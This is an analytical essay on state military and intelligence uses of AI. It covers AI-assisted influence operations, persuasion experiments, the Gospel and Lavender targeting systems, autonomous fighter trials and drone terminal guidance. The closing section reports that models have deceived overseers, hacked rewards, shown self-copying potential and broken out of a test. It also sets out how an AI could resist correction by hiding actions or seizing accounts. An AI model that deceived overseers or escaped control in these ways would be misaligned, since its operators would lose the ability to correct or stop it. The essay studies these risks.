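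Before the PLA developed the concept of cognitive domain operations, it had the "three warfares" of psychological, public opinion and legal warfare. According to a 2019 Jamestown Foundation article, the newer concept began as a way to disrupt an enemy's military decisions in wartime, and the PLA extended it to whole societies in peacetime once social media made them easy to reach. The article describes the capability as at an early stage, citing PLA authors' inconsistent terms and their writing about their own shortcomings. A later Jamestown Foundation article, *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions*, calls this the main concept for Chinese military influence operations and reports that the PLA was planning to use it against Vietnam.

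AI is now a large part of these plans. According to FPRI (2025), an American think tank, the PLA wants to combine AI, big-data analysis and psychological operations to manipulate an enemy's perceptions, degrade its decisions and control the flow of information before and during a war. War on the Rocks warns against reading this as mind control, and considers it more useful to ask whether the PLA has built AI into its doctrine and planning well enough to rush an adversary's decisions or take control of them. American and Taiwanese officials say only that the PLA continues to experiment.

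The PLA has also published requests for technology to generate and detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* interprets these requests as part of an effort to develop tools for psychological warfare and "cognitive targeting". Such requests are good evidence of intent, but they usually mean that the buyer doesn't yet have the technology.

### Where AI enters an operation

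Running an influence operation requires studying the audience, writing messages, getting people to see them and finding out whether they had any effect. AI helps much more with some of these tasks than others.

Operators study an audience by collecting posts and sorting people by location, politics or mood. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus*, which argues for American operations of this kind, proposes AI agents that gather material from human-approved sources, filter it, flag shifts and suggest when and where to release a message. Some operators are already trying to automate this work. In 2025 OpenAI banned a user who wanted help promoting a social media "probe" for a government client. The probe could supposedly scan six large platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Bans China-Linked ChatGPT Accounts Over Suspected Surveillance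 Misuse*.

Writing is the easiest part of an influence operation to automate. Shivam's *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* describes how LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites. Anthropic found at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Claude rewrote the same story for readers with different politics, producing each version in a fixed format that could go straight into the publishing system.

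Getting people to see the articles was harder. LKM had about 70 accounts on X to match its sites and more than 250 others that posted comments, but most of the articles attracted little attention from real readers. A model can invent a person and keep that person's opinions consistent across posts, but it can't give a new account followers. Operators can get around this by buying advertisements, placing articles in real newspapers or impersonating someone the audience trusts.

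OpenAI and Anthropic rate how far an operation has spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Anthropic put LKM in Category 2 because its material stayed mostly among its own sites and accounts. In Category 3, material reaches several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4 it reaches mainstream media. OpenAI has given a 5 to an operation that prompted politicians to comment. These ratings don't show whether an operation changed anyone's mind, since a post can reach a million people who already agree with it.

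### The GoLaxy papers

The most detailed public evidence about a Chinese influence system is 399 pages leaked from the company GoLaxy. Goldstein and Benson, two researchers at Vanderbilt University, revealed the pages in August 2025 and later published them. Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, told The Record that he was very sceptical at first.

Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. The papers indicate that the company has worked with senior figures in the intelligence services, the Communist Party and the military, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it.

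GoLaxy publicly advertises that it gathers data and analyses opinion for Chinese companies and the government. In documents described in a New York Times report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it claims that it can also reshape opinion on the government's behalf and target individual users with its Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. According to Lawfare, the system collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates "resilient" fake personas. GoLaxy has profiles of thousands of American political figures, including congressional leaders, according to Vanderbilt University (2025). Its campaigns targeted Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Record reports that it may also have been active in the United States, but the profiles alone do not show that it ran a campaign against American politicians.

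In an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted, Goldstein and Benson argue that the greatest danger is now slow, subtle manipulation of everyday online conversation rather than a flood of falsehoods. They have much better evidence that GoLaxy built a system than that it works. Thomson, of The Register, quotes the researchers' translation of the company's claim that the system "has already produced certain political effects". GoLaxy sells propaganda, so it has a strong incentive to claim this, and no public account of the papers seems to include a measured change in anyone's opinion. However, subtle manipulation would be hard to notice, so the lack of visible results doesn't prove that GoLaxy failed.

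### A campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". The operations involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, including forging documents and impersonating American officials.

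In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, but it refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to edit a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The reports also mention Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, that the operators ran on their own systems.

OpenAI found hashtags and cartoons online that matched the plan, but almost no audience for them. The most-watched YouTube video had four views, and the most-viewed cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the accounts within days. The campaign went ahead despite ChatGPT's refusal, but it did not succeed even with models that lacked OpenAI's usage rules.

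### Russian networks

A Russian network called Rybar used one ChatGPT prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. The sample is tiny and the tweets were worded differently, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold difference in views.

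Another Russian campaign used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a fake Israeli think tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's website were copies of real academics' work. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the site and to remove wording that might reveal them as Russian speakers. Their Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category 3.

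The most successful operation OpenAI has disrupted relied much more on people. On 8 October 2026, the company announced it had banned Russian accounts behind an operation it calls Dark Clark, which tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators ran a fake research organisation whose local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who they worked for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

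The operators said they impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

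OpenAI gave Dark Clark its first rating of 5, although the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. LKM published nearly 9,000 articles with Claude's help and was rated 2. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on the same day also did well by placing stories in real publications. It invented seven journalists and got almost 100 articles into about a dozen outlets. KJZZ reports that operations that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

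The operators' claims of success are unreliable. CNA reports that the Russian group asked ChatGPT to find incidents the group could take credit for, even if it had not been involved. Internal reports also seem to have inflated the campaigns' effectiveness with misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. If superiors in Moscow believe such reports, they may know less than OpenAI about which tactics work.

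It is also unclear how much of this work the Russian state does itself. OpenAI did not identify who was ultimately behind Dark Clark. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), an earlier Russian operation looked like the work of a marketing company and used AI tools from several firms.

### American requests for influence tools

The public evidence about American AI influence tools consists mainly of procurement wish lists. The Intercept (2025) obtained a US Special Operations Command document listing technology the command hopes to buy within five to seven years. The list includes machine-learning software to "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments". According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document*, the command wants a contractor to supply "agentic" AI for its Military Information Support Operations, the official name for psychological operations.

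In 2023, the command had shown interest in using deepfakes for influence operations, Futurism reports. The Joint Special Operations Command later looked for technology to create fake online personas that could fool other users, though it wanted them for gathering information rather than spreading messages. None of these documents shows that a contractor delivered a working system, so there is no effect to measure. They suggest that as recently as 2025 the command did not think it had what it needed.

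### AI against champion debaters

The takedowns show how far messages spread, but experiments are a better test of whether AI can persuade anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a preprint from researchers at AISI, Oxford and elsewhere, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, paid participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

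The human persuaders were 56 debaters, including four world champions, and they had considerable help. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before a second round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's additional shift |
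|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

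Propagandists may also be encouraged that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and that participants largely could not tell when claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a professional fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but the ratio between total donations was smaller because people in the control group could also give. The canvassers had to type every message and could not paste in prepared text.

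Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

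All the AI persuaders were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so the experiments can't show whether a secret state model would be more persuasive, but they set a high standard for one to beat. They also leave out much of what makes influence difficult in practice. The people in them had agreed to take part, had little at stake and were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it would be hard to hold people's attention for 14 minutes outside a paid survey.

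### From one conversation to a country

Having this kind of conversation with a million foreigners, at 14 minutes each, would take one human persuader about 233,000 hours, or more than 110 years of full-time work. AI removes nearly all of that labour. Paying the million people to take part, at the experiment's rate of about £12 an hour, would cost £2.8 million, which a state could easily afford. But a covert operation can't openly recruit participants, so it has to find them one by one on platforms that delete fake accounts. If the operation went as well as the experiment, opinion among those people would be about two points higher on a 100-point scale several months later.

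The government would also struggle to find out whether it had worked. To detect a difference of δ points between people exposed to a campaign and a similar group who were not, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people to survey in each group as:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If σ is 25 points, which is an assumption, detecting a shift of 1.9 points takes about 2,800 people per group. If only one in ten people in the target population had the conversation, the average shift would be 0.19 points, and the survey would need about 277,000 people per group. Most influence operations reach a much smaller share of a population than that, so their effects on opinion could be real and still too small for any ordinary survey to detect.

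Randomised experiments would solve part of this problem, because an operator who randomly chooses who sees a message can compare those people with people who did not see it. A government that controls a social network could run thousands of such experiments on its own citizens and train a model on the results. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because transcripts labelled with persuasion results could be used to train persuasion models. A state with millions of such transcripts might gain a real lead in these models, but large technology companies are at least as well placed to collect the data. No public evidence shows that a state has trained a model this way.

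### Do states have an advantage?

States have more personal data than most private operators, including intercepted messages and police files. The experiments suggest that mass persuasion depends heavily on the volume of claims, which does not require secret data. Personal data is probably more useful for pressuring particular people. The Chinese status reports describe harassing dissidents' families and spreading a fake obituary of one dissident, Jie Lijian. OpenAI says the group's social media posts had little visible impact, but calls its direct contact with targets "allegedly high-impact". The evidence for that impact comes mostly from the operators' own claims.

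Controlling platforms helps a government mainly at home, where it can remove opposing views as well as promote its own. Abroad, its operators depend on companies that can delete their accounts.

Freedom from usage policies gives a state little advantage over other users, who can get the same freedom from open-weight models. Operators also don't seem to need the best models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that only one of the misuse cases it describes involved the company's Fable or Mythos models. That was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI didn't solve the main problem, which is distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Models have improved greatly since then, but the 2026 cases mostly support him.

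These cases are a biased sample. AI companies see only the operations that use their products, and they have a commercial interest in finding that the products did little harm. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi only because someone used ChatGPT for the paperwork. As with hacking, more careful intelligence services may go unnoticed, and they might also be better at distributing their content.

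Public evidence suggests that a state's advantage comes from the resources around the AI, such as money for front organisations, patience and legal protection for staff. Dark Clark achieved more by employing local people and impersonating officials than by generating text. The Iranian operation suggests that private contractors can copy many of these advantages, but they would have more trouble matching a police force that can threaten a dissident's relatives.

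The PLA's original aim of influencing military decisions is much harder to assess. Reaching a commander during a crisis might require access to a secure network, recordings of a superior's voice and knowledge of which orders would seem plausible. An intelligence service could have all of these, and a public model could help it forge the message. A false order believed for an hour could do more damage than years of posts on X. None of the public evidence on GoLaxy or the banned accounts describes such an operation, and social media statistics would not reveal one.

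## Joining AI to weapons: target selection and autonomous flight

A targeting system can be deadly even if the model inside it is mediocre, because its output goes to people and machines that are meant to act on it. A forged order, by contrast, does damage only if someone obeys it.

### What a weapon adds to a model

A model connected to a weapon receives live data from sensors, such as cameras, radars or a tapped phone network, instead of a fixed set of test examples. Its output enters a firing chain, in which an armed force locates a target, chooses a weapon, approves the attack, fires and checks the result. The people who approve the attack have legal authority to use force, which no company has. Afterwards, the armed force can sometimes learn whether the model was right about the target, and developers can use that information to train the next version.

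A benchmark measures how often a model is wrong. The number of wrongful attacks also depends on how many targets it proposes and how carefully people check them:

Wrongful attacks = N × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of proposed targets, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch. The formula assumes that the force attacks everything that passes review.

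Suppose analysts propose 50 targets in a year, 10% of them are wrong, and careful reviewers catch four of the five errors, which leaves one wrongful attack. A model then proposes 100 targets a day for 11 days. Only 5% are wrong, but hurried reviewers catch one error in five, so 44 wrongful attacks follow. The army makes far more mistakes with the model, even though the model's error rate is half the analysts'.

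### The Gospel and the pace of bombing

The error and review rates in that example are invented, but the numbers of targets come from Israel. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reports that Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI-based system produced 100 a day during an 11-day operation in 2021. In November 2023 the army confirmed that it was using a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, including the homes of suspected militants.

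+972 Magazine also collected figures for the targets that Israel attacked in Gaza in successive operations, which give these daily rates:

| Operation | Days | Targets attacked | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The pace of strikes was lower in 2021 than in 2012, before the army had its AI target centre, which suggests that AI alone did not set the pace. Much of the later rise probably came from changes in policy. About half of the 2,687 targets in the first five days of the 2023 war were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence sources said that commanders had also accepted many more civilian deaths per strike.

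The Gospel's larger effect may have been to keep the army from running out of targets. Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had used up its targets of military value within a few weeks. In 2023 it kept striking, and had hit more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

### Lavender's list

Lavender rates people instead of buildings. Human Rights Watch (2024) bases its technical description partly on a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, who described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

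The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, which trains on a list of people the army believes are militants and a large population whose status is unconfirmed. Ordinary supervised training would need confirmed examples of both militants and civilians. The software looks for characteristics that distinguish the people on the list, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, suggested possible signs in a 2021 book, including sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

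If Lavender did rely on changes of address, that sign would have become almost useless once the war displaced some 1.7 million people. The training labels were also doubtful. Fortune (2024), summarising the press investigation that revealed Lavender, says the training data included some civil defence workers, so the model may have learned to treat rescuers' habits as suspicious.

Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and officers reportedly chose the score above which someone became a target. At one point, it reportedly listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The intelligence officers who described the system said it was wrong in about 10% of cases.

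That 10% must refer to people on the list, because if Lavender had wrongly flagged 10% of Gaza's roughly two million residents, the list would have had about 200,000 names. Taken at face value, the figure means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were not militants. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths.

Even 90% accuracy may be too high an estimate. It would mean that the list correctly identified 33,300 militants, while Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Lavender also searched for members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, but it would still have had to find nearly everyone in both. The list may have used a broad definition of membership, or the accuracy rate and the list's size may come from different versions of the list.

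### Twenty seconds per person

One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male, according to an excerpt from the investigation in Longreads (2024). This check catches a woman the system has wrongly marked, but it can't distinguish a fighter from a male rescue worker. A second program, Where's Daddy?, tracked marked people's phones and alerted operators when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home. This also endangered anyone living with a wrongly marked man.

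At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for 100 analysts working eight hours a day. Half an hour might not have been enough to settle a hard case, but the army's target centre had hundreds of staff, so it could probably have used the list and still spent longer than 20 seconds on each name.

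In a statement to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. UPI (2024) reported that, after the newspaper published its report, an army spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

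The two sides' accounts of the examination can both be true, since a rule can require an independent examination while officers in a hurry spend 20 seconds on it. The claim that no system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation. However, the officers are anonymous, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems. RUSI still concludes from the available evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

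A civilian laboratory could easily build Lavender's model, because the learning method is public and works on an ordinary computer. The laboratory would lack the surveillance of a whole population, the secret list of known militants and the power to bomb anyone. Lavender is therefore an example of a system lead. Its danger depended heavily on the army's rules, and +972 Magazine quotes Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch stressing that "those are human decisions".

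### From simulated dogfights to live intercepts

Flying a fighter requires much more skill from the model itself. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents that flew simulated F-16s. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won against much larger competitors, including Lockheed Martin. Its agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds.

The simulator gave the agent exact information about its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides. According to Defense News (2024), the agents had also not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Software loses nothing in a simulated collision, so it flies differently from a pilot who values his life.

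DARPA moved the agents into the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16, in December 2022. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulations but no major problems. In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit and never had to take over. The Air Force declined to say how often the AI won, so outsiders don't know how well it fought.

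According to Edwards Air Force Base, the programme's engineers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. Few organisations have a fighter whose software they can change in this way. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft in May 2024 as it pursued another jet at more than 550 miles an hour.

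In April 2026 the X-62A began using a real sensor to find its opponent. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that test aircraft often chase a target that exists only as a data file, because real sensor data is noisy and incomplete. This time a pod on the aircraft tracked a T-38 training jet by its heat and passed the data to an AI agent, which steered the X-62A into position to attack. Unlike radar, an infrared sensor doesn't reveal the aircraft carrying it, but it doesn't measure distance directly.

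Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company does not say how many attempts failed. Even if none did, 27 successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of about 10%. The tests also ended with the aircraft in position, without a missile launch, and the T-38 is a trainer rather than a modern fighter.

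The tests are expanding to more aircraft. The Air Force's VENOM programme fits F-16s with equipment that lets AI agents fly them. It began flights in June 2026 and put an agent in control about a month later, with pilots monitoring from the cockpit, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026). *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that the X-62A carried an agent from an outside developer in April and will get a radar next. Outside the United States, the German company Helsing had its AI fly a Swedish Gripen E fighter in mock long-range combat in mid-2025, including a flight against a Gripen with a human pilot.

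Heron's victory suggests that a civilian laboratory could train a good dogfighting agent. The learning methods are public, and the contest used an open-source flight simulator. The laboratory would still lack a fighter, pilots to supervise the agent and accurate data on real missiles. Lockheed's agent used classified infrared data, which a civilian developer could not get without the government's help. An agent trained on enough of this data could itself be more capable than a civilian one, but no public test compares the two on the same sensor feed.

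### Ukrainian drones in the last stretch

Ukraine's small attack drones use much simpler autonomy, and use it in combat. A pilot normally steers such a drone by watching video from its camera. As the drone descends towards its target, hills or buildings may block the radio signal, and jamming can cut it off. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects the target from a distance and a small computer takes over. The computer finds the same object in each new video frame, measures how far it is from the centre, and steers the drone to re-centre it.

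The best-known estimate of the benefit is in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, CSIS, 2025). Bondar writes that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, so one or two drones can do work that used to take eight or nine. If hits were independent, a unit would need 15 drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit at a 15% hit rate, but only two at 75%. The benefit could be even larger in practice, because a jammer that stops one manually flown drone will probably stop the next.

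Other figures suggest a smaller improvement. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a Ukrainian attack-drone team, reported in War on the Rocks in 2025 that, by his own count, about 43% of the team's sorties hit the intended target. The figure fell to 20–30% if he included missions the team declined because of weather, technical problems or jamming. Compared with 43%, a 75% hit rate is about a 1.7-fold improvement, not a fivefold one. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for 2026, or a test in which the same crews attacked the same kinds of target with and without terminal guidance.

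The war also produces training data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. Ukraine gives units points for confirmed hits, and units can exchange the points for equipment. The BBC reported in 2025 that officials check the claims against video. The scheme encourages crews to upload footage and supplies some of the labels that Maven's developers had to create by hand. In March 2026 Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that Ukraine would let allies train AI on its battlefield data, which he said included millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights.

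The footage has a gap where terminal guidance matters most, because a drone that loses its radio link stops sending video and its crew may never see the final approach. Unless another drone is filming, developers get the least feedback from the flights in which the software had to guide the drone without a pilot. Footage that crews upload to claim points also overrepresents hits.

A civilian laboratory could easily build the tracking model, and consumer drones have followed cyclists and skiers for years. But the laboratory would lack explosives, permission to attack and regular practice against enemy jammers. Limited access to combat footage is another barrier, which Ukraine's data-sharing reduces by letting approved foreign developers learn from its footage without fighting a war. Russia collects its own footage, so neither side has a secure lead.

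### The case against a focus on frontier models

Lavender and a drone's tracking software are very different from the frontier models that most AI safety policy addresses. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that this policy focuses on whether such models might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and neglects the AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and targeting.

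Rules based on computing power can miss dangerous military systems. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A system that scores two million people from their phone records needs only a tiny fraction of that, so it could contribute to thousands of deaths without coming near the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the same problem applies to other rules, such as the EU's AI Act, which also uses a computing threshold and exempts systems intended exclusively for military purposes.

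Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that commercial models help supply the targeting systems with personal data. Developers train these models on personal information from websites and data brokers. An adversary can sometimes extract parts of the training data by prompting a model, or use the model to infer things about people. Personal data collected for advertising could therefore help an army compile a target list, even if a law forbids selling the original data.

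Their evidence for the first argument is stronger than for the second. They acknowledge that the Gospel and Lavender are not general-purpose models, and Lavender's data came from Israeli surveillance, not from a chatbot's training set. In their example of a commercial model identifying strangers, a face-recognition service found web pages about each person and the model read them, so the personal facts came from those pages, not from the model's weights. Google Photos is a closer link between consumer technology and the war. The Israeli army used it to identify people in Gaza, according to a New York Times report cited by +972 Magazine.

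Armed forces have since begun using general models for targeting, as Khlaaf and colleagues expected, but mainly by connecting them to intelligence feeds. Removing personal data from a model's training would do little to prevent this, because the armed forces supply the names.

### Why general models might still be more dangerous

People who focus on frontier models can accept all of this and still think general models are the larger danger. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made that case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), warning that general systems able to act and pursue goals on their own could enable large-scale attacks or irreversibly escape human control.

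Lavender scores people from one kind of data, makes no plans, and would be useless to a thief without an army and a surveillance network. A general model could help a small group that has neither, in any country, and many copies of it can run at once. Khlaaf and colleagues called the weapons risks hypothetical and wrote that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. Those claims were easier to believe in 2024, before Mythos Preview found software flaws that experts had missed for decades and OpenAI's models broke out of a test into another company's systems. Neither event shows that a model can help build a biological weapon, but both make it harder to dismiss general models as a source of new dangers.

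The disagreement is largely about how to compare documented harm with harm that might be much greater. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of ten million deaths averages 10,000 deaths a year, which would justify serious attention. But nobody can measure that probability, while investigators can study documented harm by interviewing officers and counting strikes. Governments could address both kinds of harm, since requiring a minimum review time for AI-generated targets would not interfere with testing frontier models.

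In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that governments assess whether to develop military-only models that are not based on commercial ones, partly because an enemy could plant harmful examples in the public web data that commercial developers use. They admit that such models would still make mistakes and could leak their training data. The models would probably start out weaker than commercial ones, but any advantage they gained from secret data would belong to the state, and no company would have a copy to test.

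## Whether narrow capabilities threaten loss of control, misuse or escalation

The officers said that Lavender did what they asked and that they chose how little time to spend checking its output. Their accounts describe misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do harm and it does what they ask. In loss of control, a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Escalation means that a conflict grows in scale or violence, whether or not anyone intended it. The first state to gain a narrow capability could make any of these more likely, but for different reasons.

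### What loss of control requires

To escape its operators' control, an AI system needs a goal, or at least a learned tendency, that diverges from what they want. It also needs enough general competence to act on that tendency when circumstances change, since a fixed trick stops working once someone blocks it. Finally, it needs some means of resisting correction, such as hiding its actions or taking over the accounts of the people who could switch it off.

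In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory preprint, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe a rogue AI in similar terms. They cite experiments in which models deceived their overseers, were more persuasive than people and showed some potential to copy themselves to other computers. They warn that a system combining these abilities would have different motives from a human enemy and might be impossible to deter. The experiments tested the abilities separately and did not show that any existing system combines them.

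A system's tendency to diverge from its developers' aims doesn't have to be sinister. Training rewards whatever raises a score, and the score rarely measures exactly what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that played a boat-racing game and learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

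An object detector like Maven's has diverging tendencies in a weak sense, such as relying on yellow dust to recognise people, which its developers did not want. But these tendencies can only make it draw boxes in the wrong places. It has no information about its operators, and it stops when someone disconnects it.

A radar jammer that learns in flight comes closer to posing a risk of loss of control, because it chooses actions and adjusts them to the results. It has to infer its success from the radar's response, so it could learn to favor signals that make the radar appear to have lost its target over signals that actually hide the aircraft, which would be reward hacking. But the jammer is competent only with frequencies, power and timing, so it can't work out that a pilot is about to switch it off. A badly trained jammer might block its own side's radio link, including an order to stop,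 but only by accident, and the order would get through once the crew changed channel. Its speed is more worrying, because it could do damage before anyone noticed, although engineers could correct it after landing.

A cyber agent is usually a general model with tools. It reads documentation, writes programs and changes its plan when an approach fails, so it has the competence that the detector and the jammer lack. The skills it uses to break into other people's computers also work on the computers meant to contain it. Two incidents in July 2026 provide some evidence on whether such agents have diverging tendencies.

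### The argument that only misuse and escalation matter

The argument for leaving loss of control out of the discussion of narrow military leads has three premises:

1. A system can escape control only if it has a diverging tendency, general competence and a means of resisting correction.
2. Narrow systems lack the competence and the means.
3. The hazardous capabilities in which a state is likely to lead are narrow systems.

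If all three are true, a state's lead in a narrow capability does not bring loss of control closer. The remaining risks are that people will use the capability to do harm or that it will make a conflict worse. Governments could then deal with military AI through the laws of war and arms control, and leave the problem of controlling AI to the companies that build frontier models.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, though it leaves out systems that do harm too fast for anyone to intervene. The second is right about the detector, the jammer and Lavender, whose model only scores people. The third is the weakest, because a state's lead may be in a narrow task that a general model performs. States' clearest leads are in what surrounds the model, and the model itself is increasingly a commercial one. If the NSA does use Mythos to break into foreign networks, it leads in a narrow task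 that civilians may not lawfully attempt, but Mythos is a general model.

### General agents with narrow tools

Even a truly narrow system can become part of a more general one. A jammer cannot plan an air raid, but a language model that plans one could call the jammer's software much as it calls a calculator. The combined system would have the model's competence and tendencies as well as the jammer's transmitter. Maven has moved partway toward such a combination by adding language models, though people still approve the strikes.

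In such a combination, the tendency to diverge comes from the general model, which civilian laboratories also have. The state adds weapons, sensors and footholds in foreign networks, which no laboratory can give an agent. A system lead of this kind would make a loss of control more harmful, but not necessarily more likely. Operators can reduce the harm by restricting the agent's tools, for example by letting it read detections but not direct aircraft. In a war, they would face pressure to lift these restrictions because waiting for approvals takes time.

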